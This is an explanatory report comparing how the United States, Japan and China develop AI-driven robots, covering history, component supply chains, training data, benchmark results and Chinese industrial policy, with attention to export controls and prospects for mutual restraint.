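# Robotics and AI in Silicon Valley, Japan and China: National Competition and the Prospects for Shared Restraint

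## What is being compared, and how did the three centres arise?

The United States, China and Japan are the three main countries where companies and governments are combining robotics with artificial intelligence. American firms, many of them in Silicon Valley, south of San Francisco, are strong in general AI models and hope to profit by using them in robots. China has more factory robots than any other country, and its government has made AI-driven machines central to its economic plans. Japan has led the world in making industrial robots for decades and is running short of workers. The three countries trade and compete with one another, and many of these machines would be as useful to an army as to a warehouse. Whether the three could agree on limits to what they build, and keep to them, depends a good deal on what each is competing for.

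### One task or many

Engineers use the word "robot" fairly strictly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines one as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or puts them in position. This definition excludes chatbots, which move nothing. Members of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, rely on ISO's vocabulary when they count machines.

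The International Federation of Robotics, in *Industrial robots*, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes" for use in industry. This is usually an arm on a factory floor. Although it can be reprogrammed for different jobs, it repeats one fixed task until somebody programs a new one and, often, changes the tool at the end of the arm. The same arm may weld car doors this year and stack boxes the next.

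A general-purpose robot would do many tasks in many places with little reprogramming. The best-known attempts are humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped. The International Federation of Robotics sets out the reasoning for this shape in *New IFR position paper on humanoid robots published*. People have built their surroundings to suit the human body, so a machine with similar proportions and movements may fit in where a factory arm can't. Humanoids are a type of legged robot, as are quadrupeds, the four-legged machines often called robot dogs.

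A robot arm built for one task needs fewer joints than a general-purpose robot, so it is simpler to control, which makes it faster and more reliable. For that reason the International Federation of Robotics, in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), expects industrial robots to remain the backbone of fast, precise manufacturing, and describes humanoids in real production as still limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. A country can therefore be far ahead in one kind of robot and have made little progress in the other.

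### Why better AI models revived the humanoid

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Chinese policy documents use the word "embodied", while Japanese ministries and firms tend to say "physical AI" for the same thing. According to *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), the underlying idea is that humanlike intelligent behaviour depends on a body, perception of the surroundings and feedback from them, as well as on thought. For example, a robot that knocks over a cup while reaching for it has to notice and try something else.

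Honda unveiled a walking humanoid robot, Asimo, as early as October 2000. But early humanoids were very expensive and had little practical use. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, they mostly served as publicity for their makers' other products. The society attributes their revival to cheaper joints that yield when pushed, 3D printing, and AI that generalises from one situation to another.

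That last change matters most for the link with Silicon Valley. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) recounts that earlier AI models for robots usually learned from data about one task and transferred poorly to others. Large models of the kind behind chatbots improved perception and planning. Developers then built vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and output the robot's movements. A person can also now teach a robot a task by demonstrating it instead of writing a program.

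The venture capitalist Modar Alaoui told O'Brien (2025), in *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots*, that Silicon Valley investors had long thought robots too complicated, too capital-intensive and "boring, honestly". The chatbot boom changed their minds, and they began to invest in robotics.

Not everyone in the field is convinced. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, writes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that people have only a "vague notion" of how generative AI and humanoid robots are related, beyond a shared reliance on deep learning. In September 2025 he predicted that today's humanoids would not become dexterous, however many billions investors spent on training them. Similarly firm predictions have proved wrong elsewhere in AI, and robots are improving, but dexterity remains difficult. *Robots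 are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, December 2026) counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks that robots were only then working out, although other robots could already do backflips.

### Three different things called a national programme

In this report, a national programme means a government's goals, funding and rules for a technology, together with the firms that carry out the work. This definition fits all three countries because it does not require a single plan under one authority, and only China comes close to having one.

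Since the 1950s the Chinese government has issued a plan for the economy every five years. The current one runs from 2026 to 2030 and gives robotics a central place. Thousands of plans for individual industries and regions have to conform to its outline. Private companies do much of the work, but officials set the targets and subsidies they work under.

Japan's government also writes long-range plans, and it revises its basic plan for science and technology every five years. Its planning relies more on agreement, with officials, company engineers and academics drafting the country's long-term research programmes together. The economy ministry has long brought rival firms together in joint projects and paid part of the cost.

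"Silicon Valley" is the loosest of the three labels. Here it means a set of private American firms, some of which are based elsewhere (Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse robot, is in Oregon). Several of the best-funded build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The US government supports these firms and restricts them, above all in what they may sell abroad, but it does not direct them. The International Federation of Robotics lists American research programmes in its survey of government funding, including one for unmanned military systems, and the Defense Department has put substantial money into humanoids. But the IEEE society judges that the United States lacks a government-backed strategy for robot hardware. O'Brien reported that the head of the American robot makers' trade association was lobbying for a stronger national strategy at the end of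 2025.

This difference affects how each government could carry out a promise of restraint. The Chinese government can, at least on paper, pass a promise down through its whole system of plans, while the US government would need laws or contracts to bind firms that answer to their own investors.

### From New Jersey to Japan

The first robot to work on an assembly line was American, but it did not come from Silicon Valley. General Motors installed it in 1961 at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, to unload a die-casting press, a machine that forms metal parts in a mould. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger designed the robot, and their company, Unimation, built it in Connecticut. The Henry Ford, the museum that now owns this first Unimate, gives its weight as 3,000 pounds in *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. Its hydraulic arm followed steps stored on a magnetic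 drum, according to Guinness World Records in *First industrial production robot*. Most industrial robots are still built around an arm and a stored program.

The United States lost its lead. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, Japan has been the largest maker and exporter of industrial robots for about half a century. The society estimates that in 2022 Japan supplied 45% of the world's industrial robots and exported nearly 80% of those it made. Its strength was precise hardware. The society also suggests that Japan has kept spending heavily on robots partly because it restricts immigration, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to machines when workers are scarce.

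### The Fifth Generation and the American reply

By the early 1980s Japanese industry had caught up with the West in one field after another, and the government tried to get ahead in computing. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the forerunner of today's economy ministry, launched the Fifth Generation Computer project. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes the project's aim as a new technology for computers that work with knowledge. A new central institute, ICOT, ran the project with staff on loan from the computer manufacturers.

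ICOT committed to logic programming, in which a program is a set of statements that the computer treats as true, and running the program means having the computer prove something from them. For example, if a program contains the statements "Kyoto is in Japan" and "whatever is in Japan is in Asia", a computer asked what is in Asia can prove that Kyoto is, and gives Kyoto as the answer. Planners measured speed in logical inferences, or steps of proof, per second. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000. ICOT aimed to reach between 100 million and a billion by spreading the work over many processors at once.

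The engineers built five models of such machines, the largest with 512 processors, and the whole effort cost about 54 billion yen over eleven years. When the Japanese showed their work at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, a computer scientist there told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that they were "pretty much on track", although the newspaper itself reported that the project had drifted away from artificial intelligence. By 1992 opinion was harsher. The New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* put the cost at $400 million and said the project had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

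Two things had gone wrong. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that cheap general-purpose machines overtook the specialised ones. The designers had also adopted a language for running logic programs on many processors that committed early to one line of proof and dropped the others, which lost much of what had made logic programming attractive. Japan did gain hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers trained in advanced computer science.

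The project's effect abroad was largest at the beginning. Observers spoke of "Japan's challenge", according to *Project START*. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, Europe with ESPRIT, and the United States with a research consortium of computer companies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice what Japan had spent, trying to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. By 1985 it had 92 projects under way at 60 institutions.

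Strategic Computing also failed at its main goal. From 1987, a new head of the office running the program cut AI funding deeply, believing that AI would not be the next major technology. But some of the narrower work succeeded. The project's self-driving land vehicle combined cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors in a way that later driverless cars adopted. A program for planning military transport, which DARPA introduced in 1991, saved enough money by 1995 to offset the agency's previous thirty years of spending on AI.

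The New York Times wrote that the Defense Department acted "in part" to meet the Japanese challenge, and the army had its own reasons to want tanks that could steer themselves. But when DARPA began its program, the Japanese project was only a year old and still in a preliminary research phase that its planners expected to last three years, so the Americans were responding to a plan. Japan was also an ally, and its project was a commercial and scientific venture, yet part of the American response was military. If a plan could have that effect between allies, we should expect published targets for robots to have at least as much effect between the United States and China.

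### China's turn to robots

China started out as a buyer of robots. Foreign companies had moved much of their production there, so it had factories before it had machine makers. In 2015 the government introduced Made in China 2025, a policy to turn a country known for cheap labour into a leader in advanced manufacturing. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025) describes how robotics became one of the policy's ten priority sectors. The policy covered robots for factories, services and special purposes such as military use. It also called for breakthroughs in parts China was importing, such as precision motors, gears and sensors. Provinces and cities added their own grants.

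China installed 14% of the world's new industrial robots in 2012 and 52% in 2022. The Made in China 2025 policy cannot explain all of that rise, because the period begins three years before the policy existed and much of the growth came from the number of factories in China. Foreign suppliers provided most of these robots at first. According to the International Federation of Robotics, local suppliers still accounted for only 30% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2020, but their share reached 57% by 2024.

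Foreign governments objected to the subsidies, and some responded with trade penalties. Beijing then dropped the policy's name but moved its goals into later plans. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) argues that the pressure made the Chinese leadership more determined to do without foreign technology. Other readings are possible, since the policy had aimed at self-sufficiency from the start. Still, the episode suggests that pressure meant to slow a rival's progress can speed it up.

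### Restraint and denial

Shared restraint is a limit that rivals accept together on what they build or how they use it. Four kinds matter for robots and AI.

- Limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. States could ban some of these weapons and require human control over others.
- Limits on arming commercial robots. A quadruped that a company sells for inspecting pipelines can also carry a gun. Such a machine is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and a limit could bind the makers, the buyers or both.
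- Limits on the development of frontier AI, such as a ceiling on the computing power that goes into training a model. These would reach robots indirectly, through the models that control them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are awkward here, because no later agreement can call them back.
- Common safety rules. These already exist in a modest form: an ISO committee has written safety standards for industrial robots and for service robots. Even so, some makers of robots that work alongside people follow national or in-house standards instead.

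An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country only under licence. A government can use it to keep a technology from a rival without the rival's consent. Cheung recommended that the American commission support controls to limit China's access to AI chips, robot joints and navigation sensors, alongside more American spending on AI for combat. These controls would restrict only China, while the United States sped up its own development.

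Shared restraint also binds the country that proposes it. Each side gives something up, so each wants verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Several countries can also practise denial together. Cheung wanted Japan, Germany and South Korea to help secure supply chains and prevent technology transfers to China. This takes a good deal of cooperation, but it is still denial because the restricted country never agreed to the limit.

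## How is an AI robot built, and which country makes which part?

The AI chips, robot joints and navigation sensors that Cheung wanted to keep from China are among the main parts of a humanoid. No country leads in all of them. *Embodied AI*, by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness that gives Japan an A for motors, gears, screws and sensors, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. American companies get the A for computing and data processing.

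### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose somebody tells a humanoid robot to put a cup on a shelf. Speech recognition software turns the words into text, and a camera in the robot's head supplies an image. A vision-language-action model cuts the image into small patches and converts the patches and the words into lists of numbers. Its developers trained it on recordings that pair images and instructions with the movements a robot made, so it can calculate a suitable next movement from these numbers.

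Google DeepMind's RT-2, which MERICS treats as the first model of this type, produced movements much as a chatbot produces words. Its designers divided the range of each movement, such as how far the hand shifts left or right, into 256 steps, and the model picked one step for each. After the hand had moved a little, the model repeated the calculation with a new camera image, which lets a robot correct itself if a cup slips. Many newer models produce a short sequence of movements at a time, so that the arm doesn't have to stop and wait for the next calculation.

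The model usually sets a target for the hand, and a simpler, faster program works out which joint angles will put the hand there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For an arm with two 30 cm segments, this is school geometry. If the cup is 42 cm from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend to almost exactly a right angle, because 30² + 30² is 1,800 and 42² is 1,764. A humanoid's arm has more joints, so many combinations of angles reach the same point, and the program has to choose one that doesn't drive the elbow into the robot's chest. Controllers in the joints then compare each angle with its target, hundreds of times a second or more, and adjust the current to the motor.

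Developers split the work this way because large models are slow. A walking robot may need 50 commands a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model OpenAI released in September 2026, lasted five seconds when it took over a quadruped's walking at that rate. The same model did well with a robot arm when it only had to choose positions for the hand and left the joints to a lower layer. Researchers at Anthropic also found that language models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.

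The fast programs have to run on a computer inside the robot, because a humanoid that lost its connection mid-step would fall over. Smaller vision-language-action models can run there too. The largest language models run in data centres, so the robot sends them images and waits for an answer.

### Inside a joint

The G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, has 29 joints, each moved by an actuator. Most of the scarce parts are in the actuators.

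An electric motor works best when it spins fast, but a knee or shoulder has to move slowly and with great force. A precision reducer is a gearbox that converts the motor's fast rotation into slower, stronger rotation. Harmonic Drive, a Japanese company, is the best-known maker of a type that suits robots because it is small and has almost no looseness between its teeth. This type has a thin, flexible toothed cup inside a rigid toothed ring, with an oval plug inside the cup. The motor turns the plug, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring's at two opposite points that move around the ring as the plug turns. If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup 200, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth. The motor therefore turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets 100 times the motor's turning force, minus losses to friction.

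The teeth have to fit very closely, because on a 60 cm arm an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder moves the hand by about a millimetre, enough to miss a small socket. The cup must also bend twice in every turn of the motor, for years, without cracking. So a company can't match the product just by copying the drawing.

Some joints need a straight push instead of a rotation. A screw provides this push by driving a nut along its thread. In a ball screw, steel balls roll between the screw and the nut to reduce friction. A roller screw uses threaded rollers instead of balls. The rollers touch the screw in more places, so a roller screw can carry heavier loads, but it is harder to manufacture.

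The motors are servo motors, which turn to a commanded position and hold it. Magnets containing rare earths, a group of metals, let a motor produce more force for its weight. Force sensors in the wrists, fingers or feet measure how hard the robot is pushing, so it can hold an egg without crushing it.

| Part | What it does | Some leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision reducer | Trades a motor's speed for force | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco (Japan) |
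| Ball and roller screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | Schaeffler (Germany), THK, NSK (Japan) |
| Servo motor | Moves a joint to a set position | Yaskawa (Japan), Siemens (Germany), Inovance (China) |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make motors stronger for their weight | JL Mag and other Chinese companies |
| Force sensors | Measure contact | ATI Industrial Automation (United States) |
| Onboard AI computer | Runs the robot's models | Nvidia (United States) |

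MERICS reports that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts, but a count of companies is a poor guide to who makes the hardest parts. Schaeffler, THK and NSK together supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. A Chinese robot maker can buy most of its parts nearby and still depend on a few factories in Germany and Japan for these screws.

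Japanese companies seem to want to keep it that way. TrendForce's *Diverging Humanoid Robot Strategies* (2025) describes Japan as improving actuators, sensors and control systems to make entry harder for others, while American and Chinese companies rush to release complete humanoids. At a Tokyo trade fair in 2025, Harmonic Drive showed flat reducers for a humanoid's neck and arms and tiny reducers for its fingers. Nabtesco is strongest in larger gearboxes for the heavy joints of factory arms, so it has less to gain from humanoids unless they become stronger. But Chinese companies are replacing foreign parts quickly, and MERICS warns that they may learn to make the high-end parts too.

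### The price of leaving China out

The American bank Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's second-generation Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. Much of the saving comes from the electric car industry, because Chinese companies already make batteries, cameras, laser scanners and motors for cars in enormous numbers, and a humanoid can use many of the same components.

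Whether $85,000 matters depends on the cost of the worker the robot replaces. MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that if a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back within two years, a humanoid can cost at most 160,000 yuan. Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, so they would take about four to six years to pay for themselves. If prices rose by the same factor of 2.8, even the cheaper ones would take more than ten years.

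The payback calculation is based on a robot that does everything the worker did. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has described humanoids in Chinese factories as "only half as efficient as humans". That would double the payback time, though a robot that worked a second shift could make up the difference.

Higher wages in the United States allow a higher price for a robot. If a worker costs $50,000 a year, the two-year rule allows a price of $100,000. By Morgan Stanley's estimate, the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost well under that limit if Chinese parts were used and would exceed it if they weren't, even before assembly and software. An American company that gives up Chinese parts may therefore lose the market it hoped for, at least until other suppliers become cheaper.

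Finished robots show similar price gaps, although the comparisons are rough. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 at around €11,650, Optimus at about €25,800 and Atlas, from the American company Boston Dynamics, at over €120,000. But the G1 is about as tall as a child and can't lift as much as Atlas, which explains part of the difference.

### Chinese bodies, American computers

Chinese robot makers, in turn, depend on the United States for computing. Most major Chinese humanoid makers work in some form with the American chip company Nvidia. UBTech, Unitree, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive its Jetson Thor, a module that combines a powerful AI processor with the electronics for handling sensor signals.

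They rely on Nvidia's software as well. Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in Isaac Lab, an Nvidia program in which a simulated robot tries a movement many times and gets a higher score for better attempts. Galbot used another Nvidia program, Isaac Sim, to generate simulated hand grasps. A company that has built its training methods around these tools would have to redo much of that work to stop using them, even if it found an equally good chip.

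MERICS calls this strong dependence a risk for China's young industry. American export controls have so far focused on chips that train large models in data centres. The Jetson processors are less useful for such training because they move data to and from memory relatively slowly and can't link with other chips. But the controls could change as these processors grow more powerful.

The models are mostly American too. Alongside Google DeepMind, MERICS names Nvidia's GR00T, Stanford University's OpenVLA and robot maker Figure AI's Helix. Chinese teams have made progress on narrower problems. Galbot, for example, has separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work, whereas a general-purpose robot would need one model that could do all three. However, OpenVLA is an open-weight model, so Chinese companies can download it and build on it.

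### Why training data is scarce

Companies trained chatbots on text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of what hands feel during tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Robot developers need images, instructions, joint positions and preferably touch data, all matched in time, and they have to produce most of this themselves. An operator who repeats a thirty-second task without a break makes 120 recordings an hour, all of one task on one type of robot. Another company's robot may have different hands and cameras, so the recordings are hard to share.

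China relies on the state and plentiful labour to collect training data for robots. MERICS describes large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups. AgiBot also runs its own facilities, where it records robots working in different settings. A public centre can spread the cost of collection over many companies and, if officials insist on common formats, make the data easier to share. But it could also gather a lot of data from robots that will be out of use within two years.

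American companies mix simulation with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and the robot records the movements. Boston Dynamics uses both for Atlas. Operators demonstrate tasks on the real robot and a simulated one, and staff sort and label the recordings before training. The Texan company Apptronik has a data-collection site of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, according to Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot*. It has set up similar data collection at Google DeepMind and at customers such as Mercedes-Benz. The customer sites provide data from real workplaces, but only as fast as customers accept the robots.

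Simulation is cheaper, since a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. It works well for walking, where the physics is fairly simple. Cloth, liquids and slippery plates are much harder to simulate accurately, and a robot trained in a poor simulation may fail when it handles the real object.

Japan has many working factory robots, and its companies hope to use the records from these machines and their operators. The records contain years of exact positions, motor loads and faults from real production. They are useful for improving existing factory work but probably less useful for a household robot, because a welding arm repeats the same few movements thousands of times, often with no accompanying camera image or instruction. Japanese companies also gather demonstrations. Kawasaki's newest humanoid, Kaleido 9, can be controlled by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, and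 the Toyota Research Institute works with Boston Dynamics on Atlas.

Recent results have made it less clear how much of this data robots will need. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five attempts "astonishingly good". A researcher at Carnegie Mellon University also gave the model a video of a person doing a new task, and the model made the arm do the same task on the first try. If a general model can learn a task from one video, collecting data with a warehouse full of teleoperators looks less valuable.

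But the model had trouble with contact, which robot data is supposed to teach. 机器之心 reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Its successors are better, though it isn't clear why. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, compares language models' robot skills with their coding skills, because these models control robots by writing code. The newest leaders do far better on robot tasks than their coding scores predict. Playground believes that developers have begun training them specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, robot data still matters and the frontier labs have started to collect or buy it.

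### How well the robots work

Company videos are poor evidence of what robots can do, because many of the humanoids that dance or kickbox in them are following a prewritten program or being remotely controlled by a person. Trials and repeated tests are more informative, as long as we know what the robots had to do.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says that Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the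 time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, who credited the success rate to a few weeks of extra training and said performance fell only slightly on the real line.

This is a real factory job, and a good result for a humanoid. But Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robot's speed. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%. Even at 96%, a robot that filled 500 orders in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and someone would have to catch those errors.

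A robot's success also depends heavily on its hands. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous version of the model. With multi-fingered hands, Apollo unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it screwed a bulb in only 36% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers succeeded at precise insertion in 89.6% of attempts, so for now simple grippers are the better choice for factories that don't need fingers.

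A MERICS report from earlier in 2026 found much the same limits in China. It concludes that Chinese humanoids "remain far from being fully autonomous machines" that perceive and respond in real time. Most are in small trials at single sites, where they carry loads, sort materials or do simple inspections. They struggle with jobs such as assembling cables and inserting small parts, which require close hand-eye coordination across several steps.

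The models have improved a good deal since then. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested general language models on a simulated Unitree G1, using ten household and light industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). A model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Full success scored 100, and partial progress earned part of that. To pass the coffee task, for instance, the robot had to pour at least 150 ml of water through the filter and spill no more than 5%.

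OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average score of 71.0 and full success in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 full successes. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

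Tests on real robots also have to deal with worn gears and imperfect cameras. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, used real two-armed robots for its Ember-0 test, which covers 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. Human reviewers marked the steps, failed grasps and collisions. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

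That doubling came from changing the AI model, not from better robot arms. A robot can therefore become much more capable after it is sold, and an agreement that only counted or inspected robots would miss the change.

Speed and cost are still serious problems. In another test with real robots, Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and that each completed task took about half an hour and $115 of computing. The company calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, each in three minutes and for $12. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, especially as two models released eight days apart account for most of the gain. Playground also has a commercial interest, because it sells robot evaluations. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would finish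 only about a quarter of the tasks.

Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. The roboticist Benjie Holson believed home robots were 15 years away when he designed a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of household chores. Robots began to meet the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

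## What does China want from robots and AI, and how does the state steer its firms?

In June 2026 two Chinese government bodies told ten provinces and cities, along with centrally owned state companies, to put humanoid robots into real workplaces by the end of the year, even though the robots aren't yet good at the work. Officials are in a hurry partly because they expect robots to help with several problems at once, according to government documents.

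### What Beijing hopes to gain

The government wants China to remain a manufacturing country as it grows richer. In the 15th Five-Year Plan (translated by Euclera), the government commits to keeping manufacturing's share of the economy at "an appropriate level" and upgrading factories with AI. The plan lists robotics among the emerging industries and embodied AI among the "industries of the future", along with quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The government promises more funding for these future industries and ways of sharing the risk with investors.

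China also wants robots to make up for its shrinking workforce. The plan calls for output per worker to grow faster than the economy, which can only happen if the number of workers falls. In 2025, for example, the economy grew by 5% and output per worker by 6.1%, which implies about 1% fewer workers.

That decline is slow, but a robot that works well could replace somebody next year. MERICS points out that China has nearly 300 million migrant workers, most of them in precarious jobs, and youth unemployment of around 17%. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council, China's cabinet, asks officials to promote AI in dangerous jobs and in those that employers struggle to fill, and to favour innovation that creates jobs. Companies may not follow these priorities once robots become cheap.

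China's most detailed aim is self-reliance. The Five-Year Plan calls for breakthroughs in basic parts, including high-precision ball screws, gears and high-performance motors. Chinese robot makers still buy the best of these from Japan and Germany. The plan also calls for high-performance processors, for which these firms depend on Nvidia.

The government is equally open about its military aims. It wants to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to make it easier for the armed forces to adopt civilian technology. The industry ministry's 2023 guidelines list guarding important sites, rescue work and handling explosives as uses for humanoids. MERICS observes that many robot companies try to avoid military and security work but may find it increasingly hard to avoid ties to the army or police. Foreign governments that read these documents have little reason to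 treat China's civilian robot programme as purely civilian.

### From guidelines to adoption targets

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote those 2023 guidelines specifically for humanoids, which it expected to become the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric cars. It aimed for China to have humanoids in batch production and two or three companies with global influence by 2025, then a secure supply chain and an industry large enough to drive economic growth by 2027.

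The ministry divided the technical work into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and limbs. The brain is a large AI model that perceives and plans, and the cerebellum is the faster software that controls movement. The guidelines also promised to help leading companies sell shares on the stock market, which later mattered a good deal to Unitree.

The AI Plus policy of August 2025 is much broader. The State Council wants AI used in six fields, from science and industry to public administration, and wants new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Smart devices include robots, but also AI phones, computers and connected cars, so China could come close to the target with AI phones in nearly everyone's hands and almost no robots. For robots, the policy matters more as a signal to local officials that the State Council wants them to put AI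 to use and will tolerate some failed experiments.

A companion policy applies the idea to factories. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for officials to select 1,000 model enterprises and bring three to five general-purpose large models into wide use across manufacturing.

The Five-Year Plan has a short paragraph on embodied AI, in which the government promises coordinated training sites, better models and parts, and faster commercialisation of humanoids. But none of the plan's twenty headline indicators concerns robots. The plan sets the direction, and ministries, provinces and cities set numerical targets in their own plans.

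Those lower levels can move faster than the plan. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics concluded that, under the plan, humanoids would be commercialised towards the end of the five years. A month later the industry ministry wanted them in regular use by December.

### The June 2026 campaign

The industry ministry ran the campaign with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies. According to Economic Information Daily, the ministry admitted that models, robot bodies and real-world data still had shortcomings. It argued that training in real workplaces would let companies share data and lower the cost of trial and error.

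工信微报's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026) gives the full text of the notice. Each of the ten provinces and cities had to pick at least 20 workplaces, and each participating central company at least ten. They had until 30 June to submit plans and until 30 November to report results. By the end of the year the campaign was to produce more than 100 valuable uses for robots and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand.

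The Chinese wording of that last target refers to a capacity to deploy 10,000 robots, which officials could declare without having that many at work. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) instead reports the target as support for deploying 10,000 units by the end of the year.

The quotas suggest the same caution. The ministry's sample application has ten robots in one workplace. At that rate, ten provinces and cities with 20 workplaces each would use 2,000 robots. Reaching 10,000 would take another 800 workplaces, which is the combined minimum quota for 80 central companies.

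In each workplace, the host company forms a consortium with a robot maker, suppliers of models and parts, and research institutes. The host opens its premises, provides data about the work and sets measurable goals. The partners agree in advance who will own the resulting technology. The host or an outside body then tests how often the robot succeeds and whether it is safe and cost-effective. If the robot passes, the province or central company is supposed to introduce it in similar workplaces.

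These goals can be demanding. In the official planning form's worked example, humanoids plug test cables into finished battery packs, a job that exposes workers to several hundred volts. The robot must place each plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree, take no more than 15 seconds, and succeed at least 99% of the time. At that pace, one robot could make 1,920 connections in an eight-hour shift, with about 19 failures at a 1% failure rate. Apptronik's humanoid succeeded 96% of the time at an easier job, picking up brackets at Mercedes-Benz.

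Shao Hao, who runs the robotics laboratory of the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that the policy was meant to move the industry from demonstrations to tasks. He thought even six months of concentrated effort could help companies settle on workable designs. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) likewise describes a way for the state to scale up the industry, since hosts have to copy whatever works.

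The weak point is that the provincial departments that choose the workplaces also report on the results. The ministries promise successful regions and companies preference in future policies and projects, and the notice sets no penalty for falling short. Officials therefore have a reason to choose easy jobs and describe the results generously. Independent testing would help where hosts pay for it.

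The campaign also matters for restraint. Beijing gave the provinces about three weeks to produce their plans, and it could presumably ban some uses of robots just as quickly, at least by state companies. For safety and maintenance, the ministries also want black boxes like those in aircraft and better identity records for individual robots, which inspectors could use too.

### Public money, mostly at a distance

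The central government launched a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund in December 2025. A guidance fund puts public money, alongside private money, into investment funds whose managers choose the companies. MERICS puts the planned investment, including three regional funds, at 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. This averages 50 billion yuan a year, divided among robotics and other emerging technologies.

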